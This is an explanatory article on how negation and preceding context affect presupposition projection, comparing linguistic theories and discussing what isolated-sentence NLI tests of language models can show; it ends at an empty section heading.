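# How context changes presupposition projection, and what this means for testing language models on isolated sentences

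## What a presupposition is and what negation does to it

A presupposition is information that a speaker takes for granted rather than asserts. Someone who says that the cake is stale asserts something about its condition and takes for granted that there is a cake. Philosophers came to the subject through phrases such as "the King of France". Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that "The King of France is bald" is false, since France has no king. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that such a sentence can be neither true nor false. By the early 1970s linguists had found presuppositions in many other places, including verbs such as "know". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), most research since then has examined when a presupposition survives inside a larger sentence. Researchers also test language models on these inferences, because a reader who misses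 them misses part of what the speaker conveys.

*NOPE* (Parrish, Schuster and colleagues, 2021), a study of presuppositions in English texts, uses an example about whether Chet finished law school. From "Chet finished law school", a hearer can conclude that Chet reached the end of law school and that he attended it. Both conclusions are entailments, meaning they must be true if the sentence is true. A speaker who says "Chet didn't finish law school" denies that he reached the end, but the hearer still concludes that he attended, and pictures someone who dropped out.

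"Chet finished law school" can fail to be true in two ways. Chet may have enrolled and left early, or he may never have enrolled. Without further context, hearers rarely consider the second possibility.

The word that normally introduces the presupposition, here "finish", is called its trigger. Many other verbs of change are also triggers. *Measuring Bias and Agreement in Large Language Model Presupposition Judgments* (Atwell, Simons and Alikhani, 2025) uses the example "Sally left the house", which entails that she was in the house and that she went out of it. "Sally did not leave the house" still conveys that she was in the house.

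Linguists call this survival projection, and they also look for it in contexts other than negation. In *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) turn "Jo's cat yawned" into four variants: a negation ("Jo's cat didn't yawn"), a statement that the cat might have yawned, a question and an if-clause. All four still suggest that Jo has a cat, though none commits the speaker to the cat having yawned. The linguist Potts writes in a course handout that if a speaker negates a sentence, turns it into a question or puts it in an if-clause and is still committed to an inference, this is evidence that the inference is a presupposition.

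Negation alone can mislead, though. "The pie isn't tasty" suggests that the speaker has tried the pie, just as "The pie is tasty" does, so the inference looks like a presupposition. But "Is the pie tasty?" suggests that the speaker has not tried it. The negation test is also hard to apply to "too", because in "Fred didn't kiss Betty, too" we can't easily tell whether "not" applies to "too" or the other way round. For reasons like these, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends testing an inference in several linguistic environments before calling it a presupposition.

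### Common triggers

Triggers are common in ordinary English. The table lists some, with examples from the encyclopedia, from Parrish and colleagues, and from the linguist Mandy Simons's paper *On the Conversational Basis of Some Presuppositions*. Some of the examples have been shortened or adapted.

| Trigger | Example | Presupposition |
|---|---|---|
| Factive verb ("know", "realize") | Harry realized that he was a fool. | Harry was a fool. |
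| Verb of stopping or starting | China has stopped stockpiling metals. | China used to stockpile metals. |
| "Manage" | The survivors managed to scramble out. | The survivors tried to scramble out. |
| Definite description | The Prime Minister of Trinidad and Tobago stood up. | Trinidad and Tobago has a prime minister. |
| Cleft ("it is X that ...") | It was Jesus who set me free. | Somebody set me free. |
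| Clause with "before" | We danced before it rained. | It rained. |
| "Both" | Both cats on the mat meowed. | There are two cats on the mat. |
| "Again" | Jane is renting "Manhattan" again. | Jane has rented "Manhattan" before. |
| Verb with "re-" | I reheated the soup. | Someone had heated the soup before. |

A factive verb is one that linguists describe as presupposing the truth of the clause after it. They disagree about whether some verbs are factive.

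### Common ground and accommodation

The standard account of presupposition starts from the common ground of a conversation. *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?* (von Fintel, 2006) describes this as the set of propositions that the participants mutually assume they can take for granted without further discussion. Each accepted assertion adds to it. "It was Margaret who broke the keyboard" fits a conversation in which everyone already accepts that somebody broke the keyboard, and the speaker adds that it was Margaret.

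The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whose work in the 1970s shaped this account, writes in *Common Ground* (2002) that a speaker presupposes something only if she presupposes that the others presuppose it too. Believing it herself is neither necessary nor sufficient. People can adopt an assumption for the length of an argument, or keep up a pretence that everyone recognizes as one, and it belongs to the common ground for as long as they keep it up.

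An obvious objection is that people often use presuppositions to convey news. Von Fintel's example is a latecomer who says "I had to take my daughter to the doctor" to colleagues who didn't know there was a daughter. Nobody protests, and from then on everyone treats it as known that the speaker has a daughter. The colleagues have accommodated the presupposition, which means they have added it to the common ground because the speaker took it for granted. David Lewis named this process accommodation in 1979. Lauri Karttunen, who had described it five years earlier, thought that speakers rely on it more often than not.

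Accommodation has limits. Von Fintel explains that it goes smoothly when hearers have no view of their own and trust the speaker, or when the matter is too unimportant to interrupt for. Hearers do not quietly accept a controversial claim. Some triggers also make accommodation difficult, whatever the claim. "Wilma is pregnant, too" sounds odd out of the blue because the hearer needs to know who else the speaker has in mind.

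A hearer who has never heard of Chet accommodates in just this way on hearing that he didn't finish law school.

### Entailments, presuppositions and implicatures

Hearers also draw conclusions that the literal meaning of a sentence does not require. From "The knave stole most of the tarts" they gather that he did not steal all of them. They reason, roughly, that a cooperative speaker who knew he had stolen them all would have said "all". The philosopher Paul Grice called such inferences conversational implicatures. A speaker can take them back without contradiction: "The knave stole most of the tarts. In fact, he stole them all." A speaker can also take them back by admitting ignorance, as in Simons's example "George has three children, and may have more for all I know."

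Two tests, projection and cancellation, separate the three kinds of inference. A presupposition is cancelled when it fails to project where it normally would, and an implicature is cancelled when it is absent where hearers would normally draw it. The table is based on the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A trigger is "embedded" when it stands under negation, in a question, under "perhaps" or in an if-clause.

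| | Does it project? | Can the speaker cancel it in a plain statement? | Can the speaker cancel it when the trigger is embedded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | No | No | Nothing to cancel |
| Presupposition | Normally yes | No | Yes |
| Conversational implicature | No | Yes | Nothing to cancel |

The presupposition row is the interesting one. A speaker can say:

> It isn't the knave that stole the tarts: there is no knave.

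The sentence is a little emphatic, but it makes sense, and nobody who hears it will go on believing in the knave. Without the negation the result is hopeless:

> It's the knave that stole the tarts, but there is no knave.

The same contrast holds for Chet. "Chet didn't finish law school; he never went" is fine, but "Chet finished law school; he never went" is a contradiction. The linguist Gerald Gazdar concluded in 1979 that a plain statement usually entails what it presupposes. Someone who asserts that the knave stole the tarts therefore can't deny that there is a knave without retracting the whole claim. Negation removes the entailment and leaves only the presupposition, which is weaker and which a speaker can set aside.

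A speaker can also cancel the presupposition under other embeddings, such as questions. Someone can ask "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" and answer at once that it can't be, because the court has no knave. A speaker can normally cancel a presupposition only when its trigger is embedded, and even then the ease of cancellation varies. Context easily cancels the presupposition of a soft trigger such as "finish", while that of a hard trigger such as "both" is harder to cancel.

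"Cancellation" is a slightly misleading word because it suggests that the hearer first draws the inference and then withdraws it, and many scholars avoid the term for that reason. That may be what happens when "there is no knave" comes at the end, but when the relevant information comes first, the hearer may never draw the inference. Theories differ on this, so the word is useful only if it means simply that the inference is missing.

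### The law school sentence in context

In the examples so far, the speaker has denied the presupposition outright. Often an earlier remark is enough to cancel it, even one that doesn't mention law school.

Suppose someone says, "Chet never became a lawyer. He didn't finish law school." The first sentence is a supporting context because it makes it likely that the presupposition, that Chet started law school, is true. The second sentence explains the first, and it does so best if Chet enrolled and gave up. Now suppose the speaker says, "Chet went straight from college to medical school. He didn't finish law school." Here the first sentence is a cancelling context. Law school in the United States normally comes after college, and Chet had no gap before medical school in which to attend it, so the hearer is likely to conclude that he never went. "Chet turned forty last week" would be a neutral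 context, since it leaves open whether he went to law school.

Parrish and colleagues illustrate cancellation with a milder remark, that Chet just finished medical school. This suggests that he never attended law school, but a hearer could still imagine a year of law that went badly before he turned to medicine. Cancelling contexts therefore differ in strength, and also in how natural they make the sentence that follows. It is strange to say, unprompted, that a doctor didn't finish law school. The same words are a natural correction if a neighbour has just asked whether Chet, as a law graduate, could look over a lease. Anyone who writes such passages for an experiment has to give a reason for the negated sentence, or readers may invent an abandoned law degree to make sense of it.

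### Natural language inference

Much of the research on language models and presupposition uses a task known as natural language inference, or NLI. The model receives two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to label the relation between them. Wörgötter, Lai and Schuster (2026), in *There is No Spoon*, spell out the labels in the instructions that they give to models. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is true whenever the premise is true, "contradiction" if the hypothesis is not true whenever the premise is true, and "neutral" in all other cases. For the law school sentence, a typical item looks like this:

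> Premise: Chet didn't finish law school.
> Hypothesis: Chet attended law school.
> Label: entailment

The label "entailment" is hard to defend on the strict definition, because if Chet never enrolled, it is still correct to say that he didn't finish. The answer ought to be "neutral".

The item makes sense under the looser standard that most makers of NLI data have followed. Jeretič and colleagues trace this standard to an early formulation by Ido Dagan and others, who asked what a typical human reader of the premise would infer to be "most likely true", given ordinary knowledge of language and the world. A typical reader infers that Chet attended law school. The NLI label "entailment" therefore covers more than what linguists call entailment, including presuppositions that project.

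Jeretič and colleagues also point out what the reader has to do to get there. The premise is all the information there is, so any presupposition in it is news, apart from what the reader knows about the world already. The reader can arrive at "entailment" only by accommodating. And whether a reader should accommodate depends on what came before, as it does in any conversation:

| Text before "He didn't finish law school" | Best label for "Chet attended law school" |
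|---|---|
| Chet never became a lawyer. | Entailment |
| Chet turned forty last week. | Entailment, by default |
| Chet went straight from college to medical school. | Contradiction, or neutral for a cautious reader |

The negated sentence and the hypothesis keep the same meaning in every row. Only the preceding text differs, and the label changes with it. The effect also occurs without negation. Wörgötter and colleagues describe the same shift for a sentence with "might", in which Neo, the hero of the film *The Matrix*, might bend a spoon. A remark that a spoon exists in the Matrix supports the presupposition that there is a spoon, and a remark that there is none in the real world suppresses it.

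An isolated-sentence test shows the trigger sentence with no preceding discourse, so it leaves all of this out. Parrish and colleagues note that some earlier work on language models assumed for simplicity that context does not affect presuppositions. But whoever writes the gold label, the answer that a benchmark counts as correct, still has to assume a context, and for "Chet didn't finish law school" it is one in which Chet was once a law student. That is a reasonable default, but it makes a wrong answer hard to interpret. A model that returns "neutral" may have failed to connect "finish" with attending, or it may have relied on a strict reading on which never enrolling is one way of not finishing. The single sentence is not enough to tell which. A correct answer is just as hard to interpret, because a model that labelled the pair "entailment" after every possible context, including the one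 about medical school, would get full marks.

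## How theories explain a presupposition that disappears under negation

Out of the blue, "Jane hasn't stopped smoking" leaves a hearer believing that Jane used to smoke and still does. Theories of presupposition try to explain where the belief about her past comes from, and why it sometimes fails to arise. Four possibilities about Jane are enough to compare them:

| | Jane smokes now | Jane doesn't smoke now |
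|---|---|---|
| **Jane smoked before** | Still | Quit |
| **Jane didn't smoke before** | New | Never |

Each cell is a possible world, a way things might be. "Jane has stopped smoking" is true only in Quit. If "not" simply swaps true and false, "Jane hasn't stopped smoking" is true in the other three worlds. Yet most hearers conclude that only Still is possible. A theory has to explain why they rule out New and Never, and why they no longer rule out Never when someone has just said that Jane has never smoked.

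A conversation invented by the linguist Bart Geurts is a harder test, because nobody in it explicitly denies the presupposition. Qing, Goodman and Lassiter (2016) retell it in *A rational speech-act model of projective content* about a man called John, here changed to Jane. Someone who knows nothing about Jane says, "I notice that Jane keeps chewing on her pencil. Did she recently stop smoking?" The answer is "No, it's just a nervous habit." The person who asked does not conclude that Jane used to smoke.

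### Two kinds of "not"

One explanation is that the word "not" is ambiguous. It starts from Strawson's view that a sentence with a false presupposition is neither true nor false. In New and Never, Jane had no earlier habit to stop, so "Jane has stopped smoking" has no truth value there. Both kinds of "not" turn a true sentence false and a false one true. When the original sentence has no truth value, adding the presupposition-preserving "not" gives a sentence that also has none, while adding the presupposition-denying "not" gives a true sentence. The linguist Laurence Horn discussed the proposal at length in the 1980s.

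| World | "Jane has stopped smoking" | With preserving "not" | With denying "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still | False | True | True |
| Quit | True | False | False |
| New | Neither | Neither | True |
| Never | Neither | Neither | True |

"Jane hasn't stopped smoking; she never smoked" can be true only with the denying "not". Hearers therefore have to work out which "not" the speaker means from the rest of the sentence, the intonation or what they already know about Jane. The ambiguity alone doesn't favour either "not", so to explain the usual reading of "Jane hasn't stopped smoking" on its own, the theory needs the further assumption that hearers choose the preserving "not" unless they have evidence against it.

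The main problem with blaming an ambiguity in "not" is that presuppositions also disappear without the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an if-clause example about the knave and the tarts, which can be adapted to Jane: "If Jane has stopped smoking, I'm a Dutchman: she never smoked." The presupposition that Jane used to smoke disappears here, although the if-clause contains no "not".

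Defenders can reply that the ambiguity comes instead from an unpronounced operator, which can attach to any clause and turn "neither" into "false". Ordinary negation then turns "false" into "true", which gives the last column of the table. The same operator can also work in questions and if-clauses. But the theory doesn't explain how the hearer decides when the operator is present.

### Gazdar's procedure

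Gerald Gazdar's 1979 account gives "not" a single meaning. On his account, the hearer keeps a record of the speaker's commitments and updates it in a fixed order. The hearer first adds entailments, then any conversational implicatures that are consistent with the record so far. Potential presuppositions, meaning whatever the triggers would normally contribute, come last and are dropped if they conflict with the record.

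"Jane hasn't stopped smoking" entails that Jane isn't a former smoker, so she either still smokes or never did. The sentence also has a potential presupposition that she smoked before. With no earlier conversation, nothing conflicts with this presupposition, so the hearer adds it and concludes that she still smokes. If the speaker has already said that Jane never smoked, the presupposition conflicts with that statement and the hearer leaves it out.

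The procedure also explains how a presupposition can disappear when nobody denies it. Saying "If Jane ever smoked, she hasn't stopped" implies, through the choice of "if", that the speaker doesn't know whether Jane ever smoked. The hearer adds this implicature to the record before considering the presupposition. The hearer then can't add that the speaker takes Jane's smoking for granted, so the presupposition disappears.

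Besides the sentence, then, the hearer needs the record of earlier commitments and the implicatures. If the record is empty, the presupposition projects. But checking for consistency is too crude to explain every case where a presupposition disappears. "Chet just finished medical school" does not contradict the claim that Chet once attended law school. For "He didn't finish law school" to lose its presupposition, the hearer must already have inferred from knowledge of American universities that Chet never went to law school, and added that inference to the record. Gazdar's procedure allows such inferences but doesn't explain how hearers reach them. In the pencil conversation, the hearer doesn't even have an inference of that kind to add, because chewing a pencil doesn't conflict with having once smoked.

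Another objection concerns the order of the steps. Speakers treat presuppositions as old information, so it is odd that the hearer adds them last. In the 1980s, Rob van der Sandt answered this with a different test for the same effect, in which a presupposition projects if the speaker could sensibly have stated it first. "Jane used to smoke, and she hasn't stopped" is fine, so the presupposition projects. "Jane used to smoke, and if she ever smoked, she hasn't stopped" makes the if-clause pointless, so the presupposition of the conditional does not project. According to the encyclopedia, speakers do sometimes say such redundant things for effect, so the test can't depend only on whether a sequence sounds acceptable.

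### Heim's rule and local accommodation

The linguist Irene Heim proposed in 1983 that the meaning of a sentence is an instruction for changing the context. She took the context, *c*, to be the set of worlds that the conversation has not yet ruled out. Adding a sentence S, written *c* + S, keeps the worlds in *c* in which S is true. If S has a presupposition, the step works only when the presupposition is true in every world in *c*. The rule for negation is:

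> *c* + not-S = *c* − (*c* + S)

The negation of a sentence S removes from the context *c* the worlds that S would have kept. Let S be "Jane has stopped smoking". If everyone already knows that Jane used to smoke, *c* contains Still, where she still smokes, and Quit, where she has stopped. S would keep Quit, so the negated sentence removes Quit and leaves Still.

If nobody knows anything about Jane, *c* contains all four worlds. The step *c* + S then fails, because Jane did not smoke before in New or Never. The hearer has to repair the context by accommodation, and can do so in two ways because *c* appears twice on the right-hand side of the rule. Global accommodation adds the presupposition to the context as a whole. Local accommodation adds it only to the *c* inside the brackets, where the hearer works out which worlds would remain after adding S.

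| | Global accommodation | Local accommodation |
|---|---|---|
| Context outside the brackets | Still, Quit | Still, Quit, New, Never |
| Context inside the brackets | Still, Quit | Still, Quit |
| Worlds that S keeps, so "not" removes | Quit | Quit |
| Result | Still | Still, New, Never |

Global accommodation gives the reading on which the presupposition projects. Local accommodation makes the sentence mean that it is not true that Jane both used to smoke and has stopped. The presupposition is then satisfied inside the part of the sentence that "not" applies to, so on this view it has not been cancelled, as Simons points out in *On Heim's approach to the Projection Problem for Presuppositions*.

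The rule also helps with a case that looked puzzling for the law school sentence. Suppose a speaker has just said that Jane never smoked, so *c* contains only Never. Global accommodation would leave no worlds, but local accommodation leaves the context unchanged. The sentence is therefore acceptable but uninformative, which is presumably why it sounds strange unless somebody has asked whether Jane quit or claimed that she did.

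Besides the sentence, the hearer needs to know the context and where to accommodate the presupposition. When no context is given, almost everyone who works with accommodation assumes that hearers prefer to accommodate globally, so the presupposition projects. One suggestion for why is that hearers choose the stronger meaning, and a reading that allows only Still is certainly stronger than one that allows Still, New or Never. According to the encyclopedia, however, it is doubtful that hearers favour stronger meanings in general, and nobody really knows the reason for the preference.

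#### Did Heim explain projection or only describe it?

The philosopher Scott Soames showed in 1989 that Heim's rules can't be derived from truth conditions alone, as she had hoped. For example, her rule for "A and B" first adds A to the context and then adds B. "Jane used to smoke and she hasn't stopped" therefore presupposes nothing, because the first half establishes what the second half presupposes. A rule that added B first would remove the same worlds from the context, but it would wrongly predict that the whole sentence presupposes that Jane used to smoke. Since both rules fit the truth conditions of "and", Heim had to choose between them herself.

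*Making dynamics semantics explanatory* calls this the classic objection to Heim's programme, but grants that her system predicts the basic pattern quite accurately. Schlenker (2009), in *Local Contexts*, makes the same objection and replaces her separate rules with a general method for working out the context of each part of a sentence. Roughly, a presupposition is satisfied at some point in a sentence if the earlier words and the wider context would make it redundant to state it there. After "Jane used to smoke and", it would be redundant to say again that Jane used to smoke. Simons also thinks that the rules for "and" and "not" could plausibly rest on how people talk or process language, so the objection has less force against the rules needed for Jane's sentence than against Heim's more complicated ones.

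Another of Simons's doubts matters more for how hearers interpret negated sentences. If local accommodation describes what people do, hearers must actually carry out Heim's steps, which Simons finds implausible beyond the simplest cases. If it only lists the readings a sentence can have, it doesn't explain how hearers arrive at one. On that second view, Heim's rule correctly allows both readings of "Jane hasn't stopped smoking" but can't predict which one a hearer will choose after a milder remark, such as the one about the pencil.

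Scontras and Tonhauser, in *Projection without lexically-specified presupposition*, also object to the amount of accommodation. They cite a corpus study by Jennifer Spenader in which 81 of 109 presuppositions of factive verbs were not yet part of the common ground and had to be accommodated. Accommodation is hard to see as a repair if hearers need it about three quarters of the time. The best reply is to treat it as normal instead, as Karttunen already did. Stalnaker describes it as the ordinary way people's shared beliefs change when somebody speaks.

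#### Van der Sandt's structural version

In 1992 van der Sandt gave a version of this account that uses diagrams of the discourse instead of sets of worlds. The diagram for Jane's sentence has a main box for what the speaker is committed to and, inside it, a smaller box marked "not" for "Jane has stopped smoking". The presupposition behaves like a pronoun, in that it needs something to refer back to. The hearer looks for this in the small box and then in the main one, and finds it there if an earlier sentence has already added "Jane used to smoke". Otherwise, the hearer adds that information to the main box (global accommodation) or, if that would cause a contradiction, to the small one (local accommodation).

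Some good evidence supports the comparison with pronouns. The pronoun in "Either there's no bathroom in this house, or else it's in a funny place" is fine, and so is the presupposition in "Either Fred didn't leave, or else Mary knows that he left." Both sentences become odd if the first half is changed to its opposite. Still, in van der Sandt's theory the hearer moves the presupposition into the small box only when something forces it there, so the pencil conversation is as much of a problem for his theory as for Heim's.

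### Stalnaker's reasoning about speakers

Stalnaker asks what people, rather than sentences, presuppose. The encyclopedia's best example is a remark made in May 2008 by General Dan McNeill, who commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. He said of the Taliban's leader, "I don't know that Mullah Omar is alive," and added that he didn't know whether Omar was dead, either.

"Know" is a factive verb, and "Vader didn't know that Luke was alive" suggests that Luke was alive. When McNeill says he doesn't know that Mullah Omar is alive, the hearer can reason that if this were common ground, McNeill would know it too, and his statement would be false. McNeill presumably isn't saying something obviously false about his own mind, so he can't be taking it for granted that Mullah Omar is alive. The hearer of the Vader sentence can still assume that Luke was alive, since Vader may well not have known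 something everyone else knew.

Karttunen noticed in 1971 that verbs like this lose their presupposition in some persons and tenses. Stalnaker's account explains the first-person case without a special grammatical rule, which would have been arbitrary.

The same reasoning applies to Jane. A clerk at a company that keeps a list of every employee who has given up smoking this year might say, "I know nothing about Jane, but she hasn't stopped smoking this year, because she isn't on the list." The clerk clearly doesn't know whether Jane ever smoked, so the hearer can't assume that the clerk takes it for granted that she did. The clerk's ignorance is enough to keep New and Never possible, even though nobody has said that Jane never smoked.

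A hearer who reasons like this needs some idea of what the speaker knows and what both of them already accept. Without this information, the hearer relies on how people usually use the word. People who use "stop" usually take the earlier activity for granted, so the hearer infers that this speaker probably does too.

Stalnaker didn't try to explain why they usually do so, which is the most obvious gap in his account. He left open whether the habit comes from the meaning of the word or from something more general about conversation. Other writers have tried to explain it with Grice's principles. Jay Atlas argued in 1976 that a negated sentence containing a phrase such as "the King of France" would often be too uninformative to be worth saying unless the hearer strengthened it by assuming that there is such a person. "Jane hasn't stopped smoking" is similarly uninformative if it leaves three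 worlds open, and a hearer who assumes that Jane used to smoke learns something useful from it. Explanations of this kind suit some triggers better than others. Simons, for example, applies them to "stop" and to factive verbs but allows that the presupposition of "too" may be a matter of convention.

#### When can the hearer decide?

Cummins (2014), in *Using triggers without projecting presuppositions*, raises a practical problem for hearers who reason about speakers. A speaker can follow "John didn't quit his job as a police officer" with "he was a private detective", which removes the presupposition that John was in the police. She can also delay this continuation for as long as she likes, for instance by first talking about John's brother Bill, who did quit the police. Hearers who accommodate the presupposition at once may therefore have to retract it later, but if they always wait, they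 get no benefit from it.

Cummins suggests considering why anyone would say the sentence. Most likely, somebody has just asked whether John quit his job as a police officer, or has said that he did. That person already believes that John was a police officer, so the reply gives them no new false belief, even if the belief is wrong and the speaker doesn't correct it. This explanation works well for that person, but it does little to explain the case of a third party who comes across the sentence later and doesn't share the belief, which is the position of anyone who reads it on its own.

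### The question under discussion

In *What projects and why*, Simons, Tonhauser and colleagues (2010) connect projection to the purpose of the conversation. They assume that participants are always trying to settle some question, spoken or unspoken, called the question under discussion. Operators such as "not" apply only to the content that addresses this question, and the rest projects.

Their definition starts by turning a piece of information that a sentence conveys into a yes/no question. The information is "at issue" if some answer to that question would settle at least part of the question under discussion, given what the participants already know. Only information that is not at issue can project.

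"Jane hasn't stopped smoking" presupposes that Jane used to smoke. When the sentence answers "Does Jane smoke?", whether she used to smoke doesn't settle whether she smokes now, so her past is not at issue and the presupposition projects. In the pencil conversation, the question is whether Jane recently stopped. If she never smoked, she can't have stopped, which settles the question. Her past is therefore at issue, and the presupposition does not project. Unlike Gazdar's procedure, this account gets the pencil conversation right without relying on a conflict between the presupposition and the context.

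The definition is too broad because it also covers presuppositions that survive negation. A friend who has known Jane for years asks "Has Jane stopped smoking?" and hears "No, she hasn't." Jane's past is at issue for the same reason as before, yet both people still believe that she used to smoke. Simons and colleagues discuss similar cases. In one, a mother notices that all her daughter Chloe's birthday invitations are for girls and asks whether there are any boys in her class. Chloe answers, "I don't like the boys in my class." The existence of the boys answers the mother's question, so it is at issue, but it still projects.

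They have two replies. The first is that Chloe is really answering a larger question, why she isn't inviting any boys, and her answer is that she dislikes them. The second is to revise the definition so that information is at issue only if the speaker intends to use it to address the question and can expect the hearer to notice. Some words and constructions mark part of their content as background, so hearers assume the speaker doesn't intend to address the question with that part unless there is reason to think otherwise. The revised definition would also account for the example of Jane's old friend.

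The revision has a drawback, as they admit. Someone asks "Does France have a king?" and hears "Well, the king of France didn't attend the opening of Parliament." The reply suggests that there may be no king, so his existence doesn't project. The original definition predicts this, but the revised one makes it harder to explain, because the speaker seems to address the question by talking about who was at the opening, rather than directly through whether there is a king.

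There is also a risk of circularity, because when the question is unspoken, a theorist can always look for one that makes the prediction correct. Intonation limits this freedom to some extent. *The Best Question* (Simons, Beaver and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a speaker says of James, "He didn't find out that HARRY's having a graduation party", with the stress on "Harry". The stress suggests that the question is whose party James found out about. The implication that he found out about somebody's party projects, and the speaker can go on to say that Harry isn't having one. Similarly, Qing and colleagues observe that stress can make "John did not stop smoking" suggest that he never smoked.

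#### What readers do with a bare sentence

When a sentence has no context, the reader has to infer what question it addresses. Simons and colleagues compare this reader to someone who overhears a single remark on the street. Suppose the remark is "Jane doesn't know that it's raining", with no special stress. The overhearer assumes that the speaker is choosing among things that Jane might know. Only true things can be known, so the speaker must be treating it as true that it is raining. The argument extends fairly easily to "stop". Someone who overhears "Jane hasn't stopped smoking" will assume that smoking is among the things she could have stopped. Jane can only stop doing what she has been doing, so the speaker must be treating it as true that she has been smoking.

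Linguists often treat judgments about single sentences as evidence of linguistic meaning unaffected by context. Simons and colleagues think it much more likely that readers imagine a context and an intonation, and that the experimenter cannot find out what they imagined. Cummins makes the same point with a remark by David Beaver about how mysterious it is that people "make up a context" for such examples. If they are right, context still affects judgments about a sentence shown by itself, but the reader chooses that context.

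### A probabilistic listener

Qing and colleagues build several of these ideas into a quantitative model. In it, "stopped smoking" means only that the person smoked before and doesn't smoke now, with no special presupposition. The listener infers which combination of facts and common ground best explains why the speaker chose the sentence.

The central formula is:

> L(*w*, C | *u*, Q) ∝ Pr(*w*) · Pr(C) · S(*u* | *w*, C, Q)

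Here *w* is a world, *u* is the utterance and Q is the question under discussion. C is the context set, the set of worlds compatible with everything the speaker takes to be common ground. The left-hand side is the probability that the listener gives to *w* and C together after hearing *u*. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to": one works out the right-hand side for every combination and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Pr(*w*) and Pr(C) are the probabilities of the world and the context set before anyone speaks. The last term is the probability that a speaker would choose *u* in that situation:

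> S(*u* | *w*, C, Q) ∝ Pr(*u*) · L₀(Q(*w*) | *u*, C, Q)^α

L₀ is an imaginary listener who takes everything literally. This listener keeps the worlds in C in which *u* is true, picks one at random and reads off the answer to Q. The speaker prefers utterances that lead L₀ to the right answer, and α, which is set to 6, controls how strong that preference is. Pr(*u*) halves with every content word, so it is higher for shorter utterances.

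The paper builds this model in stages, which show what each part contributes. With no common ground at all, the listener gives Still, New and Never equal probability, as a strict reading of the sentence would. Adding context sets that are all equally likely barely helps, so the next stage makes some more likely than others. A speaker might well assume that Jane used to smoke, or that she doesn't smoke now, but it would be odd to assume that she has either quit or started without taking a view on which. Once the model treats that last context set as improbable, New becomes very unlikely, but Still and Never remain tied until the model includes the question under discussion.

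#### A worked example

A cut-down version of the model shows how. The speaker has just two options: to say "Jane hasn't stopped smoking" or to say nothing. Silence has a weight of 1. The sentence has two content words, so its weight is ¼. The listener compares two explanations that were equally likely beforehand:

- **A.** Jane still smokes, and the speaker takes it for granted that she used to smoke. The context set is Still and Quit.
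- **B.** Jane never smoked, and the speaker takes it for granted that she doesn't smoke now. The context set is Quit and Never.

Under either explanation, the sentence rules out Quit and leaves the literal listener with one world, so the listener is certain to answer correctly. If the speaker says nothing, both worlds remain open, and whether the listener is still certain to do so depends on the question.

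| Question | Explanation | Chance of a right answer after silence | Probability that the speaker uses the sentence | Listener's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does Jane smoke now? | A | ½ | 0.94 | 82% |
| | B | 1 | 0.20 | 18% |
| Has Jane stopped smoking? | A | ½ | 0.94 | 50% |
| | B | ½ | 0.94 | 50% |

The 0.94 comes from dividing the sentence's score, ¼ × 1⁶ = 0.25, by the total for the sentence and silence, 0.25 + (½)⁶ ≈ 0.27. In the second row silence scores 1 because, under explanation B, everyone already knows that Jane doesn't smoke now, so the speaker has no need to say anything. The sentence gets only 0.25 out of 1.25, or 0.2. The listener therefore prefers explanation A and concludes that Jane used to smoke. If the question is whether she has stopped, the sentence is equally useful under both explanations, and the listener can't tell whether she used to smoke.

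The full model, which has thirteen utterances and fifteen context sets, behaves the same way. When the question is whether John smokes now, the listener's most likely interpretation of "John did not stop smoking" is that he still smokes and that the speaker took his earlier smoking for granted. When the question is whether he stopped, the listener thinks it about 50% likely that he smoked before. When the question is whether he has never smoked, the listener even concludes that he never has.

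As printed, the formula makes Still and New equally likely, because the speaker's choice depends on the world only through the answer to the question, and "Does Jane smoke now?" has the same answer in both. The formula omits a restriction used in the paper's charts, which include only worlds that belong to the context set and make the sentence true. With that restriction, Still is more likely than New.

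#### What the model has to assume

The model needs more information than any of the other accounts: the question, the probability of each world and each context set, and a list of the other things the speaker could have said. Qing and colleagues assume that people generally care more about the present than the past, so when nobody has asked a question, the default question is whether Jane smokes now, and the presupposition projects.

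One objection to this default is that "Jane smokes" is a shorter and better answer to the question of whether Jane smokes now, so the model predicts that speakers will hardly ever use "Jane hasn't stopped smoking" to answer it. The authors accept this and reply that it explains why the sentence sounds odd as an answer to "Does Jane smoke?" The reply seems right for the spoken exchange but works less well for the sentence in isolation, because its usual interpretation then depends on the listener imagining a question that the sentence is badly suited to answer.

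Jane's old friend is also a problem for the model, which predicts that a listener who is asked whether Jane has stopped smoking will be undecided about her past. The model can naturally account for this case by treating the question as evidence. Someone who asks it about a person she knows well shows that she takes the earlier smoking for granted, which makes explanation A more likely before the answer comes. If A is nine times as likely as explanation B, the listener ends up 90% sure that Jane used to smoke. The stranger who noticed the pencil asks the same question and gets the same answer, but gives no such sign, because a stranger was in no position to know about Jane's past.

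Scontras and Tonhauser have since adapted the model to "know". They call the context set the speaker's "private assumptions", because the listener has to guess what it is. Their version also accounts for how plausible the information already was. "Cole doesn't know that Charley speaks Spanish" should suggest more strongly that Charley speaks Spanish if Charley lives in Mexico than if he lives in Korea. They tested the effects of plausibility and of the question on human readers, and the results were clearer for plausibility.

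### Where the accounts disagree

All these accounts can predict that the bare sentence implies Jane used to smoke, though some need an extra assumption about defaults. All of them can also allow the presupposition to disappear after a flat denial. Their predictions differ for the pencil conversation, because its context neither supports nor contradicts the presupposition.

| Account | Does "Jane used to smoke" project in the pencil conversation? |
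|---|---|
| Two kinds of "not" | No prediction without a rule for choosing between them |
| Gazdar | Yes, since nothing conflicts with it |
| Heim, van der Sandt | Yes, given the preference for global accommodation |
| Stalnaker | Not if the hearer sees no sign that the speaker takes it for granted |
| Question under discussion | No, since Jane's past is at issue |
| Qing and colleagues | The listener is left undecided |

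The intuition that the presupposition doesn't project therefore supports the last three theories. However, this is only one invented example, and the presupposition of "stop" disappears easily. A similar conversation with "too" or "both" might give a different result.

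## Which triggers give way to context, according to linguists

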